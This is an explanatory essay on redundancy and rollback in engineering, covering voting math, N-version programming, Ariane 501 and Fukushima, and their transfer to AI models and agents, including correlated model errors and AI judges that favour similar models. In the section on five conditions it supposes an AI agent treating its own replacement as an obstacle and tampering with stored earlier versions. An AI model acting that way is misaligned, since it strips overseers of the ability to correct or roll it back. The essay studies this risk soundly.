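# Redundancy and rollback as safety mechanisms, and whether they transfer to advanced AI

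## What redundancy and rollback do, and what they assume

Redundancy and rollback are two methods for keeping a system working, or at least harmless, when something in it goes wrong. Redundancy means having more components or safeguards than the task needs, so that the system still works if some of them fail. An airliner, for example, carries several flight computers. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state or version, as when a company reinstalls the previous release of its software because the new one is faulty. Both methods are old and well understood in ordinary engineering. It is much less clear how far they transfer to advanced AI, mostly because they rely on assumptions that people who build aircraft or databases can usually take for granted but that may not hold for AI.

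"Advanced AI" covers general-purpose models, which are neural networks that handle many kinds of task, and the agents that developers build on them. It includes both today's systems and more capable future ones. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it call tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Saving and restoring an agent therefore involves its instructions, stored notes, tools and permissions as well as the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) also treats the people and institutions around a model as parts of the system, and argues that design choices inside the model cannot make it safe on their own.

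### Fault, error and failure

At noon, a shop's engineers install an update on its payment server. The new code records an order as unpaid if the bank takes more than ten seconds to confirm the charge, even though the money has left the customer's account. This defect is a *fault*. It has no effect for some hours because the bank answers quickly. At seven in the evening the bank is slow, and the server records a paid order as unpaid. The wrong entry is an *error*, the wrong internal state that a fault causes. At eight the server goes through its unpaid orders and charges the customer again. This is the *failure*, the wrong service that users see.

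Avižienis, Laprie and Randell set out this chain in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, and their examples of faults include introducing a new software version on a running server. The hour between seven and eight matters most for designing a remedy, because a routine that compared the ledger with the bank's records then would have caught the error before it cost a customer anything. Many errors never lead to a failure, as Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues point out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. The chain can also continue from one system into another. The second charge is a failure of the shop's server, but it is an external fault for the customer's budgeting app.

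Engineers have some choice in what they call the fault. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and say the concept is there to stop an endless series of whys. The shop's engineers could blame the line of code, the tests that let it through, or a programmer's misreading of the bank's manual. The choice matters for recovery because reinstalling the old version removes the line of code but leaves the tests as they were.

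### Masking an error with duplicates

Redundancy in its purest form masks an error as it happens. Suppose three servers each calculate every charge, and a device called a voter passes on whatever amount at least two of them produce. If a stray electrical pulse corrupts one server's figure, the other two outvote it and the customer pays the right price. The advantage is that nobody has to notice the error, but masking also hides the gradual loss of the redundancy itself. One server can fail in March with no visible effect, and the shop finds out only when a second fails in June. Avižienis and colleagues observe that practical designs therefore generally combine masking with error detection.

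Servers that all run at once are active duplicates. A standby spare sits idle until a monitor detects that the main server has failed and switches the spare in. The spare takes less work to run, but recovery depends on the monitor and on whether a machine that has been idle for months still works. Engineers call the replacement a fallback when it is a simpler or older system, or a human crew.

None of this helps against the bad update if every machine runs it. Using identical copies assumes that hardware parts fail independently, and a design fault breaks that assumption. Avižienis and his co-authors would call the fault in the update "solid", because the same circumstances trigger it every time. Three servers that run the update and meet the same slow reply will all write the same wrong entry and vote for it. Against solid faults, Avižienis and his co-authors recommend diverse duplicates,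 which do the same job through separate designs. In N-version programming, the best-known software form, several teams write programs from one specification, and the system takes the majority of their outputs. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, had already recommended giving the same calculation to separate "computers" (people, at that date), and thought the check more decisive if they used different methods.

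Layered safeguards are a looser kind of redundancy, since the layers do different jobs. The shop might refuse any second charge for one order number, compare its ledger with the bank's every night, and then rely on the bank's fraud checks. Each layer can stop what the previous one let through, rather than voting with the others. The arrangement is useful to the extent that the layers miss different problems.

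### Repairing an error after someone has noticed it

Rollback deals with an error after someone has noticed it. In a survey of fault-tolerant computing, Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978) distinguished backward recovery, which returns to a past state, from forward recovery, which moves on to a corrected one. By Friday morning the shop has had enough complaints to know about the double charges. Its engineers can respond in several ways, but each leaves some effects of the error in place.

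| What the engineers do | What this puts right | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Restart: stop the program and start the same version again | Anything wrong in working memory | The faulty code, the wrong ledger entries, the second charges |
| Rollback of the software: reinstall Monday's version | The faulty code | The wrong entries, the second charges |
| Rollback of the data: restore Monday night's ledger | The wrong entries | The faulty code, the second charges, and a ledger with no record of genuine sales since Monday |
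| Roll-forward: correct the entries and install a repaired version | The faulty code and the wrong entries | The second charges |
| Compensation: refund the second charges | The customers' balances | The faulty code, the wrong entries, and any overdraft fees in the meantime |

In practice, restarting a program fixes many failures. Avižienis and colleagues hold that most of the design faults left in large programs are "elusive", meaning that they cause failures only in a rare combination of circumstances, which may well not recur on a second attempt. Long-running programs also accumulate small errors, such as memory that they never release, and operators sometimes restart them to clear these errors before they lead to a failure.

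"Roll it back" could mean reinstalling Monday's software or restoring Monday's ledger. Reinstalling the software removes the fault but leaves the errors already in the ledger. If the shop only restores the ledger, the fault remains and the errors will return with the next slow reply. Avižienis and his co-authors distinguish error handling, which cleans up the state, from fault handling, which stops the fault from acting again. The shop needs both, but it probably should not restore the ledger, because it would lose records of sales. A sensible repair would be to reinstall the old version, correct the wrong entries one by one and refund the money.

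The word "compensation" also has two meanings. Avižienis and colleagues use it for cases where a damaged state still holds enough redundant information to work out the right value. Designers of transaction systems use it for a new action that offsets an external effect (a change outside the saved state, such as a payment or a sent message). The refund is compensation in the second sense, which is also the one that matters for an AI agent acting on other people's systems.

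### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

On Friday morning, before any repair, the shop can switch the server off. It loses sales, but nobody else pays twice. A fail-safe system can go to a safe state when something in it fails, meaning a state it can be left in without harm. The usual example is a train that brakes to a standstill. An aircraft at cruising height has no safe state within reach, so its flight controls must be fail-operational, which means they keep working when a part fails. Aerospace specifications combine the two requirements, according to Avižienis and colleagues. "FO/FO/FS" means that a system must keep operating after the first and second failures and go to a safe state after the third.

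This affects the choice of remedy, because a rollback interrupts service, if only for seconds, and a system that cannot stop needs a duplicate or a fallback to keep it running during the repair. Continuity and safety can also conflict. Dobbe takes from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety in engineering, the lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The faulty payment server is never down, yet it does harm by charging people twice. A server that shut itself off at every slow reply would be unreliable and make few sales, but it would harm nobody. Among AI systems, a chatbot can usually stop in the middle of a sentence, whereas an agent halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another may do more damage by halting than by finishing.

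The mathematics behind all this is about seventy years old. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures printed in 1956, John von Neumann (1952) proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and taking the majority result as true. He found that voting can hold errors down only if each component errs less than about one time in six. Above that rate, repeated voting brings the result closer to chance. Even with much better components, a machine of 2,500 vacuum tubes meant to run for eight hours between errors would have needed 14,000-fold duplication, and he judged such techniques impractical for the technology of the day. As components improved, far less duplication was needed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's STAR computer, running by 1969, combined spare subsystems with program rollback. In 1974 James Treybig and engineers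 from Hewlett-Packard founded Tandem Computers to sell machines without single points of failure, and Stanford's *Tandem & NonStop Computing* (2003) dates the first of them to 1975. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control*, from the late 1970s, describes SIFT, a computer for jet transports that relied on software for its fault tolerance. Work on tolerating faults in programs themselves began in the same decade, and in the 1980s the field settled on a common vocabulary.

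### The five conditions

Von Neumann assumed that every component errs with a fixed probability, regardless of what has happened before, and he himself called that assumption unrealistic. Later methods also rely on unrealistic assumptions. Avižienis and colleagues write that fault tolerance falls short because of mistakes in the recovery machinery and because faults differ from the ones its designers assumed. Redundancy depends crucially on the assumption that duplicates fail separately, and rollback requires four more assumptions.

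1. Duplicates fail separately. When several redundant parts fail together for one shared reason, engineers speak of a common-cause failure, and further copies do nothing against it. Three servers with the same bad update are the plain case. Copies of a single AI model are in the same position with respect to any defect in its weights, because they all have the same weights. Whether models from different developers are any more independent is something that only measurement can settle.

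2. Someone or something notices the fault in time. The detection delay is the time between a fault entering a system and its discovery, which for the shop runs from Tuesday noon to Friday morning. Delay is costly because later computations take a stored error as their input. Von Neumann described a small memory circuit that, after one slip, stays wrong until it slips again; such a machine "remembers its mistakes, so to speak". What counts as "in time" depends on the harm: the shop can live with three days and a round of refunds, while a flight computer may have seconds. Noticing is also not enough by itself. In Dobbe's account of control, whoever is in charge must be able to ascertain the state of the system and also to change it.

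3. A saved state from before the fault exists. The standard definition leaves a gap here. Avižienis and colleagues define a checkpoint as a saved state that existed before the *detection* of the error, and a state can easily be older than the detection and younger than the fault. If the shop kept only its last three nightly copies of the whole server, then on Friday it would have Tuesday's, Wednesday's and Thursday's, all with the bad update inside. What it needs is a known-good version, one that there is evidence to believe does not contain the fault. For a trained model even the date to look behind may be uncertain, because a defect can come from training data that went in months before release.

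4. The damage lies inside what was saved. Restoring the ledger does not put money back into a customer's bank account. The shop's server has only a few kinds of external effect and the bank keeps a record of most of them, so the engineers can at least list what they have to undo. An agent that sends emails, places orders and edits files on other companies' machines has many more, and a perfect restoration of the agent would reverse none of them.

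5. The system does not work against its own restoration. Engineers rarely state this condition, since a payment server has no preference about which version of its code runs. The nearest thing in the classical literature is the rule that designers should protect recovery mechanisms against the faults that might affect them, for instance by keeping recovery programs in specially stable memory. Avižienis and colleagues do count malicious faults as well, but the malice in their examples comes from people such as hackers and corrupt insiders, or from the malicious software that people write. An AI agent that pursues a goal over many steps might come to treat its own replacement as an obstacle to that goal, and it might also have write access to the place where its operators keep the earlier versions. Researchers use the word corrigibility for the opposite property, that of an AI that does not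 try to prevent its own correction, shutdown or replacement.

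## Adding duplicate components and estimating what they gain

Suppose each of the shop's three servers gets a charge wrong with probability p, and that one server's mistakes have no bearing on another's. The voter goes wrong only when at least two servers do. Exactly two can fail in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three can fail in one way, with probability p³. The probability that the whole unit fails is therefore

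3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If each server errs once in a hundred charges (p = 0.01), the formula gives 0.000298, or about one wrong charge in 3,400, so three servers voting fail about 34 times less often than one. The gain is larger for more reliable servers and disappears for servers that are wrong half the time. Above that rate, voting does harm because the majority is wrong even more often than a single server. Von Neumann's limit of one in six was stricter because his voting devices could also fail, whereas the formula above assumes a perfect voter. The formula also assumes that a broken server sends everyone the same wrong figure. If servers can send conflicting messages, more than three are needed to reach agreement.

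The 34-fold gain holds only while all three servers are in working order. If one has failed permanently and nobody has noticed, the vote is correct only when both of the others are right. The chance that at least one of them errs is 2p − p², or 0.0199, about twice the error rate of a single server. An operator who installs three servers and never checks them may therefore end up worse off than one who bought a single server.

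### A small shared cause

Servers in one room share a power supply and an air conditioner, and usually an administrator. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for this. It splits the failure probability of each component into a part βp, which strikes every copy at once, and a part (1 − β)p, which strikes each copy separately. For three servers the unit then fails with probability of roughly

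βp + 3[(1 − β)p]² − 2[(1 − β)p]³.

Suppose 10% of failures are common-cause (β = 0.1). The shared part then contributes 0.001 to the failure probability and the separate part only 0.00024, for a total of 0.00124. This reduces the gain from 34 times to about 8 times. Adding more servers hardly helps, because it reduces only the separate part, which is already small.

| Servers, with a majority vote | Failure probability if all failures are separate | Gain | Failure probability if 10% are common-cause | Gain |
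|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.000298 | 34 | 0.00124 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.0000099 | about 1,000 | 0.00101 | 9.9 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | about 29,000 | 0.00100 | 10 |

Adding servers can't raise the gain above 1/β, which is 10 here. Halving β to 5%, say by putting one server in another building, gives three servers a gain of about 13, more than any number of servers could reach in one room. So a designer who can afford either two more servers or a second building should probably choose the building.

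The model is crude because it treats every failure as affecting either one copy or all of them. Engineers also have to estimate β from records of past failures, which may not include the cause of the next one. For software, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted that any single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together, because the chance of a shared wrong answer probably varies with the input.

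### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Identical copies of a program have a β of practically 1 for any design fault, so N-version programming takes a vote among separately written versions, in the hope that different people make different mistakes. If they do, the voting formula applies to software as it does to hardware. Advocates concluded that each version could be less reliable than a lone program would have to be. They also concluded that testing could take much less work, since a tester could run two versions against each other on thousands of cases and take agreement as proof of a correct answer, without working out the answer by hand. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a pair for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the two programs disagreed.

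All of this depends on the versions failing independently, which nobody had designed an experiment to test. John Knight and Nancy Leveson suspected that they do not, because people working alone on a hard problem still tend to make mistakes in the same places. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they gave one specification to 27 students in graduate and final-year classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to write a program that read simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each received fifteen worked examples for debugging, and a finished program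 then had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, because a common set could have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, a program had to produce 241 results, and it failed the test if any of them differed from those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst was right on 99%.

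The independence hypothesis makes a definite prediction about how often such programs fail together. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none fails on a given test is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

A similar expression, P₁, gives the chance that exactly one program fails, so the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson observed, this comes to about 126 joint failures in a million tests, but they counted 1,255. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the predicted one, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

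The programs contained 45 faults, and about half of these appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer that rounds. In another shared fault, students checking whether three points lie on a straight line tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson did not attribute either fault to the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. Shared teaching at one university does not explain the common faults either, since in the preliminary analysis each of them appeared at both universities.

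The programmers were students, not professionals, though Knight and Leveson replied that many had worked as programmers, and that the one with the most experience of real-time systems, gained at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with the others. The size of the programs seems a more serious limit. They ran to between 327 and 1,004 lines, and large systems have many faults in the connections between parts, which this experiment could not test. Proponents of N-version programming attacked the study vigorously, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of inaccurate statements about what they had done. They had claimed less than their critics feared, namely that independence failed for this one application, so N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts without being useless. The finding has held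 up at least once since, when *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier why this should happen, without assuming that programmers copy from each other or share a teacher. In their model, θ(x) is the proportion of all the programmers who might be hired whose version would fail on input x. θ is close to zero on most inputs, but it may be large on a few difficult ones, such as three points that are almost in a straight line. Even if the teams are hired at random and work separately, their programs will still tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

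The failure probability of two versions follows directly. On a given input both fail with probability θ(x)², and averaging over the inputs that the system meets in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance. Independence would give the first term alone. Since a variance is never negative, versions from such a process fail together at least as often as independent ones would, and Eckhardt and Lee proved that the two agree only when θ is the same for practically every input, so that no input is harder than any other. Few real programming tasks can be like that.

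For a majority of three, the voting formula still applies to each input separately, so the unit's failure probability is the average of 3θ² − 2θ³ over all inputs. The effect can be large. A typical single version fails on 1% of inputs in every row of the following table.

| How the difficulty falls | One version | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 1% of programmers | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
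| 5% of inputs defeat 20% of programmers, the rest nobody | 0.01 | 0.0052 |
| 2% of inputs defeat 50%, the rest nobody | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.25% of inputs defeat 80%, the rest nobody | 0.01 | 0.0112 |

The fact that each version fails on 1% of inputs is not enough to tell which row applies. In the last row, voting makes the system worse because the majority is likely to be wrong on the hard inputs. Adding versions would make it worse still, because a larger vote is even more likely to be wrong on those inputs.

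Everyone in this model draws on the same pool of methods. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller asked what happens if the pools differ, for instance because a design authority orders one team to use a method that the other may not. In Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) diverse methods reduce the chance that several versions fail at once. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ for one and φ for the other, and the formula becomes

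P(both fail) = E[θ] × E[φ] + Cov(θ, φ).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. Suppose 2% of inputs defeat half the programmers who use one method, and a different 2% defeat half of those who use the other. A version from each group fails on 1% of inputs, and the two never fail together, whereas independent versions would do so once in 10,000 inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) measures this effect as the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate that independence predicts. A ratio below 1 means that the pair fails together less often than independent versions would.

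A designer can easily ask for the wrong kind of difference between versions. For example, using two programming languages may leave the geometry just as hard in both. Knight and Leveson's straight-line fault suggests a better approach, which is to have some teams test whether three points lie on a line by computing the area of the triangle between them. The area is zero in both cases that the students had to remember, so a programmer using this method cannot forget one of them, though the method will have its own errors, probably from rounding. To choose a useful difference like this, the designer needs some idea of which inputs are hard, and that idea may be wrong.

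The same reasoning applies to hardware. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood considers components whose failure probability varies with their surroundings. Three identical pumps are all more likely to fail on a hot day, so they fail together more often than their yearly average failure rates would imply, even though no pump affects another. Here too, forced diversity can in theory make them fail together less often than those averages imply, for example by pairing a pump that copes badly with heat with one that copes badly with cold.

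### Whether correlated versions are still worth having

Les Hatton, a specialist in software reliability, argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that a buyer's real choice is between several imperfect versions and a single version with more work put into it, so independence is the wrong standard. As Ron and colleagues summarise him, several versions can usefully improve reliability even though their failures are not independent.

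Knight and Leveson's own tables partly support him. The average program failed about 702 of the million tests. Their 27 programs make 2,925 possible groups of three, and if a group is counted as failing a test whenever at least two of its members fail it, the average group failed about 37, a 19-fold improvement. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have improved reliability more than 600-fold, so correlation removed most of the theoretical benefit but still left a substantial gain. The count is also slightly pessimistic, because two programs that fail the same test may get different results wrong among the 241, and a voter that compared the results one by one would then get them all right.

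Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agreed that the known experiments show diverse software to be more reliable "on average" than a single version. The qualification matters because any particular system may do better or worse than the average. Six of the 27 programs never failed, so a buyer who happened to pick one of them would have done better than with a typical trio, while an unlucky buyer could have combined three programs with the same fault. All 27 had passed their acceptance tests, so the tests could not distinguish the six from the rest.

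Certification rules for airliners require a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, which is over 100,000 years of continuous running. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that no experiment can justify assuming that software versions fail independently at that level, and they find the arguments for assuming it without experimental evidence too weak. A designer can reasonably use diverse versions in such a system, but cannot multiply two small failure probabilities together and offer the product as evidence of the system's reliability.

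### Ariane 501 and Fukushima

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. It carried two guidance units that measured its position and movement, one active and one running as a standby. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) records that the two had identical hardware and software, taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large to convert. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit shut down 72 milliseconds later for the same reason. The active unit also sent a diagnostic message, which the main computer read as flight data. The engine nozzles swung to their limit, and the rocket turned so far across the airflow that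 it began to break apart.

The routine aligned the guidance platform before lift-off and had no use afterwards, but it kept running for some 40 seconds of flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement. Engineers had found seven conversions that could overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to save computing time, believing that physical limits or a wide safety margin ruled out an overflow. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ was 0 on every input that Ariane 4 supplied and 1 on an input that Ariane 5 supplied within its first minute, so the software's perfect record on Ariane 4 was no evidence of how it would behave on Ariane 5. The Inquiry Board traced the shutdown to the Ariane programme's habit of designing only for random hardware failures. Switching off a faulty unit and relying on the spare is sensible against a random failure, but here it shut down two units with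 nothing physically wrong with them.

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the duplicates were at least partly different from one another. The site had thirteen emergency diesel generators. Most needed seawater for cooling, but three were air-cooled. An earthquake cut the outside power supply, and the generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami came over the sea wall and disabled most of them directly. Two of the air-cooled generators stood above the water, but it flooded the switchgear that carried their current, which made them unusable. That left one air-cooled generator, at Unit 6. The operators shared its power between Units 5 and 6 and brought both reactors safely to a cold shutdown, but the fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

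Different cooling thus provided real diversity and probably saved two reactors, but that diversity did not extend to the switchgear. Fukushima also shows why past failures are not enough to estimate β. Engineers can use years of test starts to estimate how often a generator fails to start, and perhaps how often two fail in the same week, but those records contain no information about a flood that has not happened yet. To account for one, someone has to walk round the plant and identify the equipment below the level of a plausible wave.

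### What spares do to the people around them

Some critics would object to redundancy even if every spare failed independently. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in systems with many hidden interactions and little slack, safety devices add more interactions, and that managers often use the added protection to run the system faster or in worse conditions. Similarly, Knight and Leveson mention that extra components can themselves break, so redundancy can lower a system's reliability. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, developed the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), where he examined whether more guards make nuclear sites more secure. An additional guard may be a thief. Guards may pay less attention because they count on each other, and a site that feels well protected may take risks that it would otherwise avoid.

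The voting formula leaves all of this out, because it keeps p the same however many copies there are. If people maintain each member of a trio less carefully because there are two others, p goes up. With independent failures, p would have to rise from 0.01 to about 0.059 to cancel the whole benefit. But with a 10% common-cause share, the unit's failure probability rises at least in proportion to p, so if poorer maintenance doubles p, more than half of an eightfold gain is lost.

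Commercial aviation is the best counterexample to Perrow and Sagan's criticism of redundancy. Airliners are complex machines full of duplicated parts, from engines and hydraulics to flight computers, and for many years airlines have had fewer than one fatal accident per million flights. Since the 1980s regulators have let two-engined airliners cross oceans because both engines so rarely fail on the same flight. A single cause can still disable every duplicate. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet over Indonesia (the crew restarted them), and Knight and Leveson cite a crash in which one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triple system. But such cases are rare enough to show that redundancy need not cause the harm its critics describe.

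Redundancy's share of the credit is harder to estimate because aviation also learns from its failures. Airlines fly the same few designs for millions of hours, investigators publish what they learn from each accident, and manufacturers then change the design. Airlines also take steps to keep faults from going unnoticed. Each type of aircraft has a minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be out of order at take-off and often for how long, so a failed spare is known and often has a repair deadline. Organisations that add duplicate components without these practices should not expect aviation's results.

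Leveson's objection goes further than her experiment with Knight. She holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and this applies to voting systems as much as to single machines, because voting only makes a system more likely to do what its designers specified. On Ariane 501, the supplier had followed a specification that required the processor to stop after any exception, so two more guidance units of the same design would have stopped too. In Dobbe's account of Leveson's method, the designer starts with hazards, which are states the whole system should never be in because they could lead to an accident under bad conditions. For Ariane 5, one hazard would be the main computer steering by something other than flight data. A check that the numbers were physically possible might have caught this, but estimating p for the guidance units would not have led anyone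 to add that check.

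## Checking whether AI models and AI safeguards fail together

AI developers often have one model check another's work, or put a question to several models and take the most common answer. Both help only if the models fail on different inputs. Testing whether they do takes little more than computing time, whereas the same test with human programmers required recruiting two classes of students.

The tester first has to decide what counts as a failure of the whole system, because shared errors do not always do harm. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, give the example of two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time. If the system fails only when both are wrong, it fails on 4% of inputs when the errors are independent and on 20% when they coincide completely. If either error is enough to sink it, as when two agents each move half of a database, the figures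 are 36% and 20%, and coinciding errors are an advantage. Redundant systems are of the first kind. For them the test has four steps:

1. Run all the candidates on the same inputs, drawn from the situations the system will meet in use. Record which inputs each one fails, and what wrong answer it gives.
2. Work out from the individual failure rates how many joint failures independence predicts, and compare this with the number that occurred.
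3. Replay the records with a vote, or whatever rule the system will use, and count its failures. Compare the result with the best single candidate as well as the average one.
4. Examine the inputs on which several candidates fail, and find out why.

### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

In the fullest worked example, Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor specification to AI agents. They used 69 combinations of a model, an agent program to run it (such as Claude Code or OpenAI Codex) and a programming language (Python, Rust or Pascal). Forty-eight combinations produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve produced no program, five produced one that crashed and four produced one that gave a wrong answer. They then ran the 48 programs on the same million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, most of the others failed a few hundred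 times, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

If the programs failed independently, these rates would give about 115 inputs on which at least two programs fail. Ron and colleagues counted 429, which is 29 standard deviations above that prediction. One bad program makes this 3.7-fold excess look mild beside the tenfold excess among the students' programs. It fails so often that chance alone would make it fail alongside others on about 85 inputs. Without it, the same formula predicts only about 31 joint failures, but at least 419 remain, so the excess among the other programs is more than thirteenfold. A tester should therefore repeat the second step without the worst candidates.

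Most of the shared failures came from two of the fifteen geometric conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is far larger than the smallest circle containing them when the points lie almost in a line. Changing the programming language gave little protection. Among pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the agent program helped somewhat more. Among pairs where both programs failed at least once, about a third of those from different agent programs showed no positive correlation, compared with about an eighth of those from the same agent program. But more than half of the pairs from different agent programs still failed on identical inputs.

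Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 groups of three programs, with each group deciding by majority vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They regard this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The figures need some unpacking, though. A group with two members that never fail cannot lose a vote, whatever the third does. With 27 such programs among 48, the number of groups that contain at least two of them is

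(27 × 26 / 2) × 21 + (27 × 26 × 25 / 6) = 7,371 + 2,925 = 10,296.

So 87% of the failure-free groups had no failures because they had good members. In the remaining 7,000 groups, voting was needed to remove failures, and it removed all of them in 1,548 groups, or 22%. The one bad program also accounts for much of the fall in the mean. Discarding it would have cut the average number of failures per program from 387 to 173 without any voting.

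Voting did protect against picking that program, since the worst group failed 419 times and the worst single program failed 10,469 times. Voting could not reduce failures below 419 for groups whose members shared the circle fault. A buyer who chose Codex would not have needed this protection, because none of its eleven admitted programs ever failed, but nobody could have known this from the acceptance tests. These numbers all come from one specification, with one program for each combination, and a second run would probably change them.

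### Models that give the same wrong answer

For models that answer questions, it also matters whether their wrong answers match. If three models give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation, whereas three different wrong answers leave the voter without a majority, which an operator can treat as a warning.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance, and every pair agreed more often than chance. Two models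 from different companies, Google and Writer, agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

They also looked for the causes of agreement on errors. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8. On Helm, a shared developer raised it by only 2 points, while raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added more than 5. The benefit of buying models from different companies varied a good deal between the two datasets, but in both, more accurate models agreed more on their errors.

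A simple agreement rate rises with accuracy anyway, because good models agree on right answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that corrects for this. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. Both are right on 0.64 of them by chance, and they pick the same wrong option on 0.04/3, so chance agreement is 0.653. If they in fact agree on 75% of questions, κ is 0.28. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so two models that are both nearly undecided count as similar.) Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands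 by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. The average κ rose with accuracy.

They found a related problem with AI judges. Nine models graded the free-text answers of 39 others, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

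It is less clear why errors converge. Some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract unrelated models too, so chance is a weak baseline for agreement. Faulty questions might also explain part of the trend. As models improve, a growing share of their recorded errors comes from questions with wrong answer keys, and good models may agree on those because they are right. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on hard questions, which counts against difficulty as the main explanation but does not rule out wrong answer keys. Both teams also used multiple-choice tests and models that newer ones have since overtaken.

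A later test on Colombian law shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting cannot identify which one.

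Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help seems too strong. The average model was right on about 75% of questions, and the vote beat eleven of the fifteen models, so it would have helped a user who did not know which model to trust. Unequal skill must also have held the vote back, because the weakest models counted as much as the best. But if models of these accuracies had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Flaws in the test explain some of the shortfall. Two of the ten hardest questions concern a resolution whose text the models never received, and another has an option that reads "thirty percent (10%)".

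### Committees of copies

Copies of one model are the cheapest form of redundancy. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using them in a method he called reliability amplification. In outline, the designer replaces a system that occasionally behaves badly with a committee of its copies that vote, so that the committee behaves badly less often than a single copy would. The method applies von Neumann's idea to AI decisions, and it too depends on how often the copies fail together.

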